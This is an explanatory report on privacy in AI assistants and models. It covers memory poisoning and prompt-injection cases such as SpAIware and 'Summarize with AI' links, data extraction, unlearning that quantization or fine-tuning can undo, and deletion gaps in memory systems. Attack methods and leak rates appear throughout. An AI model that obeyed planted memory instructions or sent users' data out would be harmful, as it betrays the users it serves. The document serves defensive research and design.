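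When an agent summarizes an untrusted page and saves the summary as a new memory entry, the entry can hide where the information came from. *MemLineage* (2026) calls this laundering. Suppose the engineer's agent reads on a web page that billing files should always go to an outside address for checking. The agent might save "Billing files go to the checking service." Two months later, nothing in that sentence would distinguish it from a rule the engineer had set.

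The simulated assistant in *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) merges notes on the same topic every five sessions and keeps the newest value, so a false account number from a recent email could replace the correct one the user typed earlier.

Several experiments have tested the whole sequence. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) examined whether hostile emails sent to personal agents entered memory, whether the user could see this happen, and whether the content changed the agent's behavior in a later session. The attack worked to some extent on every model and agent framework tested, and the same messages worked on different models without adjustment.

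A planted note can also lead an agent to reveal what was already in its memory. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), agents with sensitive information in memory browsed community posts written by an attacker and then carried out ordinary tasks. The attack leaked private data 69.57% of the time on average. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the rate ranged from 43.64% to 94.55%, depending on the type of information.

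### Planted notes in real products

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a planted memory to steal data from ChatGPT's Mac app. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, his own account, describes a demonstration in which a user asked ChatGPT to look at an untrusted website. Hidden text on the site made ChatGPT save, as a memory, an instruction to send the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker's server. The instruction applied to every new conversation. The app sent the data in requests for an invisible image, so the user saw nothing unusual.

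Rehberger had reported the image problem in April 2023. That December, OpenAI introduced a check on outgoing links and images, but it protected only the web version. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that websites could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He submitted the full demonstration in June, and OpenAI released a fix in September.

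The fix blocked the route the data had taken out of the Mac app, but Rehberger noted at the time that websites and documents could still plant memories. A planted memory could still give the user false information, or remain stored until someone found another way to get data out.

By 2026 ordinary businesses were trying to plant notes in AI assistants' memory to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies. Many were behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies worked in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Free software made the buttons easy to add to a website.

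Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many assistants saved the notes. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behavior in its own Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who signs a multimillion-dollar contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. None of the prompts it published asked for confidential data, but an attacker could use the same kind of link to plant a more harmful instruction.

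Coding agents have had similar problems. *StegoMemory* (2026) cites MemoryTrap, a Cisco disclosure showing that content in a code repository could reach Claude Code's persistent memory and influence later sessions. An engineer who opens an unfamiliar project to borrow a few lines of code could therefore bring malicious content into later work for their employer.

### Defenses and their costs

*The Price of Safety* describes defenses for an agent's memory at three stages. Before the agent saves a note, software can scan the text, verify its source or flag unusual entries. When the software retrieves notes, it can give less weight to those from doubtful sources. Just before the agent takes an action, such as emailing a file, the software can check whether to trust the note behind it.

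Labels showing where notes came from are useful only if they survive rewriting. *MemLineage* tracks what each note was derived from, so a summary of an untrusted page remains untrusted. But agents also need to learn from outside documents. *Ask, Forget, Repair* tests cases where a planted document contradicts something the user said, and cases where it supplies a detail the user never gave, such as a payment account. Software can compare a contradictory account number with the user's own statement, but if the user never gave a number, there is nothing to compare it with. If the software refuses every such detail, the user has to enter or confirm the genuine ones by hand.

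Labels also depend on whether the system can identify which text came from the user. Microsoft's "Summarize with AI" links put the attacker's words into the user's message box, so a system that trusts everything the user submits would treat those words as the user's instructions.

Defenses that ask a model to recognize hostile text have so far given only partial protection. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* reports that instructions to the agent, memory filters and labels on outside content all reduced planting, but even the best left a significant risk. Gao and colleagues tested defenses against SPORE in the test with 200 calls. Telling the agent never to transmit private data cut the stolen share from 80.0% to 32.5%, and having a second model screen the tool's replies cut it to 54.0%. The attackers had automatically refined their wording to get past such safeguards.

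Gao and colleagues recommend isolating tools as well as users, with ordinary software controlling which notes each tool may receive. A weather service could then get the user's city but not a customer's discount, regardless of any instructions in its replies. They did not test this proposal. Someone would have to classify the notes correctly, and a malicious billing tool could still misuse the prices it needed.

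Summaries offer some protection against word-for-word theft. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) proposes measuring this by planting a random canary in one session, then trying to extract it with direct questions, indirect questions and fake developer commands. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which storing only key facts reduced exact extraction of canaries by 64% to 76%, with almost no loss of useful personalization. But UMPeek doesn't need the original wording. It still recovered a substantial amount when defenses edited the agent's replies, while a stricter control that took earlier requests into account also made the agent less useful.

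Rehberger and Microsoft both advise users to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognize. Users can catch an obvious advertisement this way, but they are less likely to notice a planted note written to look routine. The memory pages that Jarin and colleagues examined also did not show everything the assistants had stored.

### How far laboratory rates apply to deployed products

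The 80.0% figure for SPORE is the share of records stolen after a user has connected a malicious tool and called it 200 times. The chance that an employee's memory will be stolen also depends on how many malicious tools exist, whether the company allows employees to install them, and how often an agent calls them. Nobody has measured these factors for a typical company.

Gao and colleagues also tried SPORE on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, with Mem0 supplying the memory. They built the agents themselves and used the same medical dataset, so no real user was at risk.

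| Attack | Researchers' own agent | Dify | Coze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent calls to the tool | 80.0% | 53.0% | 60.5% |
| Occasional calls, continued in the same session | 47.0% | 46.5% | 67.5% |
| One call, continued in later sessions | 76.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |

The paper says that most of the results on the two platforms exceeded 50%, but only three of the six did. The attack that relied on a planted note lost more than half its effect, probably because the researchers couldn't see how the platforms handled memory and so couldn't adapt the note to them. A leak of around 30% of someone's medical records after one call would still be serious.

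Experiments that plant false memories can overstate the risk if the memory systems they test are too simple. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user planted malicious records in an agent's memory more than 95% of the time, but under idealized conditions. *Hijacking Agent Memory* argues that many earlier attacks fail on modern systems, which select and rewrite what they save instead of storing the text as given. The attack it presents is designed to survive selection and rewriting, so these steps may not protect users for long.

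The choice of model can matter more than the method of attack. *SwarmLeak* (2026) tested five models that were told to keep certain data confidential. Withholding this data is similar to withholding persistent memory, though the test was not specifically about memory. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning disclosed some of the data in 99.4% of attacks by a single attacker, while Muse Glimmer 30B disclosed none. GLM 5.2 often retrieved protected data but disclosed it only once. A company therefore can't apply a rate measured on GPT-5-mini to an agent that runs on another model.

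The evidence from products is better for attacks that infer what a memory holds than for attacks that plant something in it. Li and colleagues tested UMPeek on three hosted memory services and on OpenClaw, a personal agent, after confirming that the systems had kept the information it was trying to recover. On all three services, it recovered more than the competing attacks did. Microsoft's count shows that companies are trying to plant memories on real users, but finding out how often they succeed would require looking at the notes saved in users' accounts.

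## Whether data can be deleted from models and memories

Suppose the engineer's company learns about the pasted billing file and asks the provider to delete it. The provider could do four different things and call any of them deletion:

- **Deleting the stored record** removes the chat from a database. It doesn't change a model that has already trained on the chat.
- **Suppressing an output** leaves the information in place but stops the system from showing it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option works roughly this way, and so does a filter that blocks answers containing the customer's name.
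- **Approximate unlearning** gives the model a short round of extra training that makes it less likely to output the file.
- **Exact unlearning** produces a model like the one the provider would have had if it had never trained on the file. The simplest way to do this is to retrain without the file.

### Retraining without the data

*A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) defines exact unlearning by comparing two procedures. If A is the training procedure, D the full dataset, F the data to forget and U the unlearning procedure, unlearning is exact when:

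distribution of U(D, F, A(D)) = distribution of A(D without F)

The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights.

Researchers use a model retrained without the removed data as their standard because it can't have learned anything from that data. It also shows what a model can still learn from the remaining data. If the customer's prices also appear in a support ticket that nobody asked to remove, a retrained model might still output them, and an unlearned model that did the same would not have failed.

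Retraining a large commercial model would mean repeating weeks or months of work for every batch of deletion requests. Developers can reduce this work if they plan for deletion before they train. In a design called SISA, they divide the data among several smaller models that are used together. They then retrain only the model that was trained on the deleted record, although each model learns from less data.

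*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes another approach, in which the developer logs a stretch of training in enough detail to replay it without the deleted data. In a test on a model with 2.8 billion weights, the replay reproduced every weight exactly, including when it left out a random 5% of the data. The method can't help with a model whose developer kept no such log.

Retraining is much more practical for a company that has fine-tuned a small model on its own support tickets. The company can go back to the model it started from, remove the tickets that contain the password and fine-tune again. This removes everything the model learned from those tickets, but not anything already in the original model.

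### How approximate unlearning works

Training normally lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the real text a low probability. Approximate unlearning raises the loss on the data to forget while holding it down on other data. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, write the objective as:

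minimize L_retain(θ) − λ × L_forget(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, and λ sets how much forgetting counts relative to keeping other knowledge. L_forget would measure how poorly the model predicts the billing file, and L_retain would measure how poorly it predicts a sample of everything else.

Using the forget term alone is called gradient ascent. It has no natural stopping point, because the training software can always make the file less probable, and it will damage the rest of the model to do so. Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces the forget term with one that weakens as forgetting proceeds:

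L_NPO = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β × r)

where r = log(probability of the text now / its probability in the original model)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how soon the push weakens as r falls. At the start, r is 0 and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the push falls to about 1% of its initial strength once r reaches −50. For a passage of 100 tokens, an r of −50 means each token has become about 40% less probable on average.

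*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) proposes MASC, an unlearning method with a built-in stopping rule. At each position in the text, MASC compares the real next token with the model's most likely alternatives, and makes the real token less likely only if it is still too dominant. Training ends when few positions still need this correction.

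This limits the probability of word-for-word copying. If the real token has a probability of at most 0.5 at 45 of a passage's 50 positions, the model will output the whole passage with a probability of at most 0.5⁴⁵, or about 3 in 100 trillion. But the limit doesn't apply to paraphrases, so a model could still state the customer's discount in other words.

These methods take much less compute than retraining. In one test on a model with 7 billion weights, MASC took about 65 seconds on a single H100 chip, while NPO with a retain term took 43 minutes.

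### What TOFU and MUSE measure

Most unlearning experiments use one of two tests. Both start by fine-tuning a model on a known dataset, so that researchers can later retrain it without part of that dataset and compare the result with the unlearned model.

TOFU consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, whom the model can't have learned about anywhere else. In its most common version, the model must forget 400 of the question-answer pairs and keep the other 3,600. MUSE uses real text, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. It measures whether the model continues a passage from the forgotten text in the original words, whether it can answer questions about that text, and whether it can still answer questions about text it was supposed to keep.

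After unlearning, a model's score for reproducing the forgotten text should match that of a model retrained without it, not fall to zero. On MUSE's news articles, Di Gennaro and colleagues found that the original model scored 57 and the retrained model scored 20. Gradient ascent scored 0, but it ruined the model, which also scored 0 on the knowledge it was meant to keep.

A low score may therefore reflect suppressed output or general damage to the model instead of removed knowledge, as *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out in its study of models that handle both images and text. Researchers check whether the knowledge is still there by trying to recover it.

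### How rounding the weights can undo unlearning

Developers often quantize a model before they deploy it, which means rounding its weights so that it needs less memory. Four-bit quantization leaves at most 16 possible values for each weight within a group:

rounded weight = Δ × round(weight / Δ)

If the rounding step Δ is 0.1 and unlearning changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both values round to 0.4, so the change disappears. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) explain in *Forgetting Only What Matters* that when this happens to many of the edited weights, the rounded model can behave more like the original. Methods that preserve other knowledge by changing the weights only slightly are especially vulnerable to this problem.

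Di Gennaro and colleagues measured the effect on the Harry Potter books. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a model that has forgotten the books as well as the retrained model should score about 14 for recall.

| Model | Word-for-word recall | Recall after 4-bit rounding | Retained knowledge before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 | 94.0 | 69.1 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.5 | 14.0 | 68.7 |
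| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0 | 49.2 | 67.7 |
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 0 | 71.3 | 47.8 |
| RMU, which redirects the model's internal signals | 11.1 | 8.4 | 60.8 |
| MASC | 0.9 | 0.9 | 65.3 |

Before rounding, NPO with a retain term appeared to have erased the books while keeping nearly all the other knowledge. Rounding restored half of the recall of the books, without an attacker or new data.

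Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods on the TOFU benchmark and describe the recovery of forgotten information after rounding a model's weights to 4 bits as systematic. However, only four of the methods had made the model forget before rounding. With the other three, the model still answered 58–64% of the questions it was meant to forget. With the four that had worked, accuracy on those questions rose from 1–4% to 5–26% after rounding. This increase is a failure for a privacy audit, but it is far from full recovery.

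Their result also applies to a particular setup, in which they trained adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to a fixed model) and simulated rounding them. When they merged the adapters into the model and rounded the merged model with standard software, 4-bit rounding did not restore the forgotten answers, though 8-bit rounding partly did for two methods.

Khan and Sohel also conclude that rounding the adapters to 8 bits is harmless, because accuracy on the questions the models were meant to forget fell to zero for every method. But three of those methods hadn't forgotten anything, which suggests that the simulated rounding had disrupted the models' answers.

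Their remedy includes rounding in the unlearning process. After rounding, accuracy on the questions the model was meant to forget stayed at about 4%, but accuracy on the questions it should still have been able to answer was also about 4%, compared with roughly 50% for other methods. They acknowledge that the method isn't ready for use.

MASC did better. On the Harry Potter books, rounding did not undo its forgetting, and there was little loss of other knowledge. On the news articles, rounding raised its recall score only from 1.1 to 5.8, well below the retrained model's 20. But MASC had cut retained knowledge to 23, compared with 55 for the retrained model, so the news result is weaker evidence that a provider could use MASC in practice.

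Wang and colleagues simulated rounding during training, on the weights that mattered most for forgetting, so that unlearning would survive it. With one common unlearning method, recall of the Harry Potter books rose from 13.0 to 75.6 after rounding. With their protection, it was 6.2 after rounding. The protected model scored only 32 on knowledge it was meant to keep, compared with 62 for a rounded retrained model, but the unlearning method had already done most of that damage before rounding. Without protection, rounding restored this knowledge along with recall of the books, as one would expect if it undid the unlearning as a whole.

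With Wang and colleagues' full method, recall scores on the news articles ended at 21–23 in most settings, slightly above the rounded retrained model's 18.5. Unprotected models mostly scored 33–34, about the same as a rounded model that had not undergone unlearning.

Rounding therefore undoes unlearning by some methods but not others, and the results depend on the settings. On the Harry Potter books, RMU still worked after rounding, but in Khan and Sohel's experiment it hadn't made the model forget at all. A provider that tests the full-precision model and then serves a rounded one hasn't tested whether the model it serves has forgotten the data. Anyone can also round published weights.

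### How more training can bring data back

An unlearned model may also recover what it lost if somebody fine-tunes it, which researchers call relearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of fine-tuning raised two unlearned models' accuracy by 27 and 30 percentage points on forgotten material from a test of hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. Some other models recovered little, but only because unlearning had already severely damaged their general abilities.

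How much this matters depends on what data the attacker needs to start with. According to *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), relearning recovers the most when the attacker trains on the forgotten examples themselves, and far less when the attacker uses indirect substitutes. A competitor who already had the whole billing file would have no reason to extract it, so a more realistic threat is an attacker who has some of the deleted records and wants the rest.

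*BLUR* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless, loosely related text reversed some unlearning, especially when the new text overlapped more with the forgotten text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the effect to format. It reports that text about different people in the same format restored the forgotten answers, but text about the same people in a different format did not.

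If format is what matters, a company could accidentally undo a deletion. For example, it might make a model unlearn one customer's configuration file and later fine-tune that model on other customers' files with the same layout. The new files would contain no information about the deleted prices, but training on them could make the model more likely to output those prices. The earlier experiment with Enron email addresses is more reassuring, because its attack hardly worked after unlearning.

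### How comparing two models can expose deleted data

Even exact unlearning has a weakness if someone keeps a copy of the old model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, reasoned that the two models differ mainly in what the deleted data taught the old one, so the difference points to that data. Their attack gives each possible next token a score:

log score = log P_new + w × (log P_old − log P_new)

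Suppose the next token in the billing file is a price, 4200. The old model gives it a probability of 0.30 and the new model gives it 0.01, while both give the word "the" 0.40. An attacker with only the old model would pick "the". With both models and w = 2, the price scores 0.30² / 0.01 = 9 and "the" scores 0.40² / 0.40 = 0.4, so the attacker picks the price.

The researchers fine-tuned two small models, then removed a tenth of the data and fine-tuned them again from the start on the rest. They gave the attacker the first half of each deleted record and counted the attack as successful only if it produced the second half exactly. The table shows the results on MUSE.

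| Attacker has | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The new model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| The old model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both models | 22.4% | 43.8% |

Retraining worked as intended, because an attacker with only the new model recovered almost nothing. For Llama-2-7B, most of the risk came from the old model, which would have leaked the data even if nothing had been deleted. But for Phi-1.5, releasing the new model more than doubled what an attacker who already had the old one could recover.

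The attack requires probabilities from both the old model and the new one, so it mainly threatens models whose weights developers have published. A company that retrains its own support-ticket model can prevent the attack by deleting every old copy, including any on employees' laptops.

### Copies in summaries, indexes and backups

Data stored outside a model's weights should be easier to delete, because the provider can find a record and remove it. But an assistant's memory also contains text that a model wrote from the original record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that deletion often removes one representation of a record but leaves copies derived from it. Many systems give older notes less weight instead of deleting them, so the right question can still retrieve them.

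After the engineer deletes the message containing the database password, the password may remain in the assistant's summary of the day's work and in a later project note based on that summary. A search index may also hold an embedding of each text, which is a list of numbers representing its meaning. Researchers can recover much of a text from its embedding, so someone may be able to recover the password from the index even after all the words have been removed from it.

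*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes further copies of deleted data that users can't see. A database may keep a deleted row in unused space until new data overwrites it. A search index may mark an entry as deleted without removing it, and backups keep the deleted data. The researchers also read the code of Mem0 version 2.2.1 and found that deleting a memory wrote its old text into a history table.

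Researchers planted secrets in ten long conversations, had a model write the memory for them, and then deleted the messages that contained the secrets. An attacker who later obtained all the storage and the current encryption keys recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. Encrypting each item with its own key and destroying the keys to the deleted messages only reduced this to 67, because the summaries in memory had their own keys.

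The proposed solution, Linera, computes each note's key from the keys of everything the model could see when it wrote the note. Destroying the original message's key makes every later note based on that message unreadable, including backup copies, without anyone having to find them. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets.

However, Linera also destroys notes that have nothing to do with the secret. If a note draws on f messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, the chance that it survives is about:

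(1 − p)^f

If each message independently has a 1% chance of being deleted, a note that draws on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one that draws on a hundred has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of the messages destroyed 73.0% of the notes when the model summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it took notes on four messages at a time. The system can rewrite lost notes from the remaining messages, but this takes extra computation.

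An ordinary user can also get deleted information back without access to the storage. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a message containing a secret code, saved a summary of the message and then deleted the original. A single direct question recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, compared with none for agents that had never received it. When they removed or rebuilt every summary based on the deleted message, recovery fell to zero in the tested settings.

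The two-thirds figure doesn't apply directly to commercial assistants, because the summaries in that test copied the original records word for word, and a real summary might leave the code out. But in another experiment, three models reconstructed the code in 62–99% of cases even when only its separate parts remained, along with a public rule for combining them.

### Clues that reveal a deleted fact

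Deleting every copy of a secret may not be enough if someone can work it out from other records. If the engineer deletes a note about a customer's 20% discount, anyone with an invoice and the standard price list can still calculate the discount. Neither document came from the note, so a system that tracks copies would keep both.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *MemCut*. They wrote 456 secrets into long simulated conversations and surrounded each with everyday messages that together reveal it. For example, a contract names a firm, a filing names its owner, and a dinner booking names the owner's spouse. They then deleted the message that stated the secret and everything derived from that message.

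The assistant became worse at answering questions about the secret, so the deletion looked fairly successful. But when the researchers gave the same model all the relevant records that remained, it worked out 85–99% of the secrets. In the simplest memory system, a model then chose ten more messages to delete. Afterward the assistant answered only 8–11% of the questions, but 41–46% of the secrets could still be worked out from the remaining records. Across all the systems tested, that share was 39–76%.

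Ten deletions should have been enough, because deleting the right five messages or fewer would have protected any of the secrets. The deletion software mostly failed because its search never found those messages. Zhang and colleagues designed every secret so that it could be deduced from other messages, so the rates would be lower for a random password, which can't be deduced that way. The test still shows that an assistant's failure to answer is poor evidence that it no longer holds the information.

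### Whether deleting a chat deletes what memory learned from it

Deleting information from a ChatGPT chat or from its saved memories generally doesn't delete it from the other, because ChatGPT stores the two separately. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, notes that OpenAI tells users they may need to delete both the saved memory and any chat that refers to the information. A user who wants to erase the details of one customer's discount may have to read months of conversations to find every mention.

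Ohrimenko demonstrated the problem in three products:

- In ChatGPT, a user shared a fact and asked the assistant to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange.
- In Copilot, a user removed a fact from the saved memories and Copilot said it would not retain it. It then used the fact again, because the chat history still contained it.
- In Gemini, a user deleted the individual prompts that mentioned a city, but the assistant's earlier replies still revealed it.

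The companies acknowledged Ohrimenko's reports, which are single examples and don't show how often deletion fails. However, all five services tested in the earlier experiment with two invented people had the same problem.

Ohrimenko's proposed system, DeLLM, records which earlier messages the model was given for each reply. When a user deletes a message, the system also deletes every reply that could have drawn on it. To avoid deleting too much, it gives the model only the most relevant messages. Like Linera, it can't delete copies that an agent has already put in emails or tickets.

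### What the law requires

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when a controller no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. The controller must also tell anyone it has passed the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The right has exceptions, such as data the controller needs for a legal claim. A court can also order a provider to preserve records, as happened to OpenAI.

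Notes that an assistant infers about a person are also personal data, so erasing only the chat may not satisfy a valid erasure request. It is less clear when the right to erasure applies to a model's weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, addressed part of this question in December 2024. In Opinion 28/2024, it concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain it through queries, using means reasonably likely to be used.

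The opinion sets no numerical threshold, so a provider can't prove compliance with a TOFU score. But its test makes experiments on extraction and unlearning relevant evidence. If a developer publishes an unlearned model and ordinary 4-bit rounding brings back people's phone numbers, the developer would have trouble arguing that the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant.

The opinion also says that authorities can respond to unlawful training by ordering a developer to erase part of a dataset or, if that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, was more flexible about individual requests in its February 2025 guidance. It accepted that cost or technical impossibility may sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns a model, and said it would consider which solutions were reasonably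 available to the developer.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to destroy models as part of settlements. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it developed with users' photos. The FTC had also accused the company of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it collected from children without proper parental consent.

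A 2023 case against Amazon is closer to the problem of derived memories. US authorities accused the company of keeping written transcripts of children's conversations with its Alexa assistant after parents asked it to delete their children's data. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. None of these cases involved a large language model. The settlements enforced consumer protection and children's privacy law, so they don't give a business a right to have its trade secrets removed from a provider's model weights.

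The engineer's company would mostly have to rely on its contract, because a corporate customer's price list is usually not personal data. If the contract requires deletion on request, a provider that has only stored the file can comply by deleting its copies and any notes derived from them. If the provider has trained a model on the file, it would need to retrain the model without the file to be sure of removing the file's influence, and few customers could make a provider do that.

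## Whether preventive data controls work

Keeping the billing file out of an AI system is easier than removing it later, but each preventive control covers only part of the file's route. Researchers have measured privacy-preserving training methods in detail, but for several other controls, the evidence is their design or figures from the companies that sell them.

### Bans and approved tools

A ban keeps confidential data away from AI providers only if employees obey it. Samsung banned generative AI tools after its engineers uploaded source code, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). The paper also cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. Among employees who regularly used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer.

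Some independent but indirect evidence suggests that people work around bans. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the coding output of more than 8,000 professional developers in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose in Italy. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Italian searches for "VPN", one such tool, also rose during the ban and returned to normal afterward. However, the searches came from the whole population, and some developers may have gone back to working without ChatGPT. An employer's ban is easier to evade than a national one because an employee can open the same service on a phone.

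*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Three people whose employers had banned AI entirely said they used it anyway on their personal laptops. One participant with some responsibility for other staff had "turned a blind eye" to such use.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) analyzes the best independent survey, which covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in Denmark in late 2024. Only about 6% of employers prohibited chatbots. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and offered training, 93% had used one at work, compared with 41% where employers did none of these. The 41% group includes workplaces with no policy as well as those with bans, so the figure doesn't show how many people defy a ban. The comparison suggests that approving a tool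 increases total use. More confidential data may then reach AI systems, though under better terms if employees use the company's account.

Security companies report that many employees use AI at work through accounts their employers don't manage. Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, an annual report on data breaches, found that 67% of users reach AI services from their work devices through non-corporate accounts, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). Netskope, which sells cloud security, puts the share using personal accounts at 47%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026). In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, 66% of office professionals had used AI tools that they thought their employer did not permit, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*. These figures show that personal accounts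 are common, but not that bans cause people to use them. Testing that would require comparing the same employees before and after a ban.

### Data loss prevention on prompts

Data loss prevention (DLP) software can inspect a prompt in the browser, on the employee's device or on the company's network before it reaches the provider. It searches for patterns such as card numbers, exact matches with listed records, confidentiality labels, or text that a classifier flags as sensitive. In the billing file, it would probably catch the line that begins "db_password =". It would catch the customer's name if the company had supplied a customer list, but it might miss the prices because they look like ordinary numbers.

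Data loss prevention (DLP) software can't inspect a prompt that an employee types on a personal phone. It may also miss a secret that someone has paraphrased or captured in a screenshot. A rule can fail even on traffic the software does inspect, as happened with Copilot's confidentiality labels.

Vendors' counts show that data loss prevention (DLP) software detects a lot. In Verizon's data, source code was the material employees most often submitted to outside AI models. Kiteworks' *Top 5 Data-Layer Takeaways in the Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), a summary by another security vendor, uses the report to argue for controlling file sharing, email and AI access through one system. Detection counts don't measure how many uploads the software missed, but a company can estimate that by sending planted test documents through its own system.

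Software that catches most confidential data can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose employees send 10,000 prompts, of which 100 contain confidential data. If the software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. A company that blocks every flagged prompt will frustrate its staff and may push them toward personal devices. If it only logs them, it will learn about a disclosure after it has happened, as at CISA, where the warnings came after the uploads.

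### Automatic redaction

Redaction software replaces each sensitive name or number it detects with a placeholder such as "[CUSTOMER_1]" before sending the prompt to the model, and can restore the original values in the answer on the employee's machine. This would have suited the engineer's request, because the assistant could find a missing comma without seeing the password or the prices.

Software that detects most mentions of a name can still leave a document exposed. If it finds 95% of names and a contract mentions the client 20 times, the chance that it removes every mention is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, assuming its misses are independent. At 99% per mention, the chance is about 82%. Software can partly solve this by replacing every copy of a name it has found once, though it may still miss nicknames and misspellings.

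Detection rates also vary by type of data. Phone numbers have a regular form that names lack. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) needed pattern rules, a language model and manual checks to label the personal details in a set of hospital records. A vendor's detection rate on tidy English forms may not hold for German medical notes or chat messages full of abbreviations.

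Removing every name from a document can still leave its secret recognizable. An invented deal memo, for example, might read, "[COMPANY A], which runs the only two ferry ports on the island, will buy [COMPANY B], its largest freight customer, before the June results." Anyone who knows the island could tell which two companies plan to merge. A formula is even harder to protect because it may contain no names. If a chemist pastes "62% resin, 31% filler, 7% hardener, cured for 40 minutes at 80°C" into an AI system, removing the product's name leaves the whole trade secret in place.

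Attackers can also use the surrounding text to reconstruct redacted details. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites research in which such attacks were highly accurate. Redaction therefore works best for isolated values that the task doesn't need, such as passwords and account numbers.

### Permission checks in retrieval

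A retrieval system can check permissions before any text reaches the model. When the software indexes a document, it stores the list of people who may open it. When a salesperson asks what a customer pays, the software searches only the passages the salesperson is allowed to read. If the salesperson isn't allowed to read the price list, the model never receives it and cannot reveal it, however the salesperson words the question.

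Using a permission check to decide which passages the model receives is much safer than giving it every passage and telling it to keep some secret. In the *SwarmLeak* tests, such instructions worked far better with some models than others. A permission check runs in ordinary software, so its result doesn't depend on how well a model follows instructions.

The check works only if the underlying permissions are right. If somebody shared the folder with the whole company years ago, the system will give the price list to any employee who asks. Few people might have found that folder before AI search. The index also has to be updated when permissions change, or an employee who has moved to another team may keep access. If an agent searches through a service account with access to everything, the software has to check the permissions of the person asking instead of the agent's. Summaries and memory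 notes need the same restrictions as the documents they came from.

Fine-tuning doesn't preserve the access rules of the files used for training. A company that trains one model on files with different rules can't make part of the model's weights available only to the finance department. It could train a separate model for each group, or leave the restricted files out and use retrieval for them.

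Another approach adds noise to retrieval. *ScoreShield* (2026) applies differential privacy to the scores that measure how closely stored documents match a question. In one test with Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 39.4% at ε = 1, below the test's baseline of 46.4%. Accuracy recovered to 52–55% at ε = 100, but the resulting privacy bound, a factor of e¹⁰⁰, is too loose to be useful. Adding noise also doesn't replace a permission check, because it doesn't control who may read a document.

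### Removing duplicates before training

If the file goes into a training set, the developer can remove extra copies. Exact matching finds identical documents, and similarity matching also finds near-copies, but both miss different documents that contain the same password. Removing copies should reduce memorization, since Noor and colleagues extracted far more of the secrets they had repeated in the training data.

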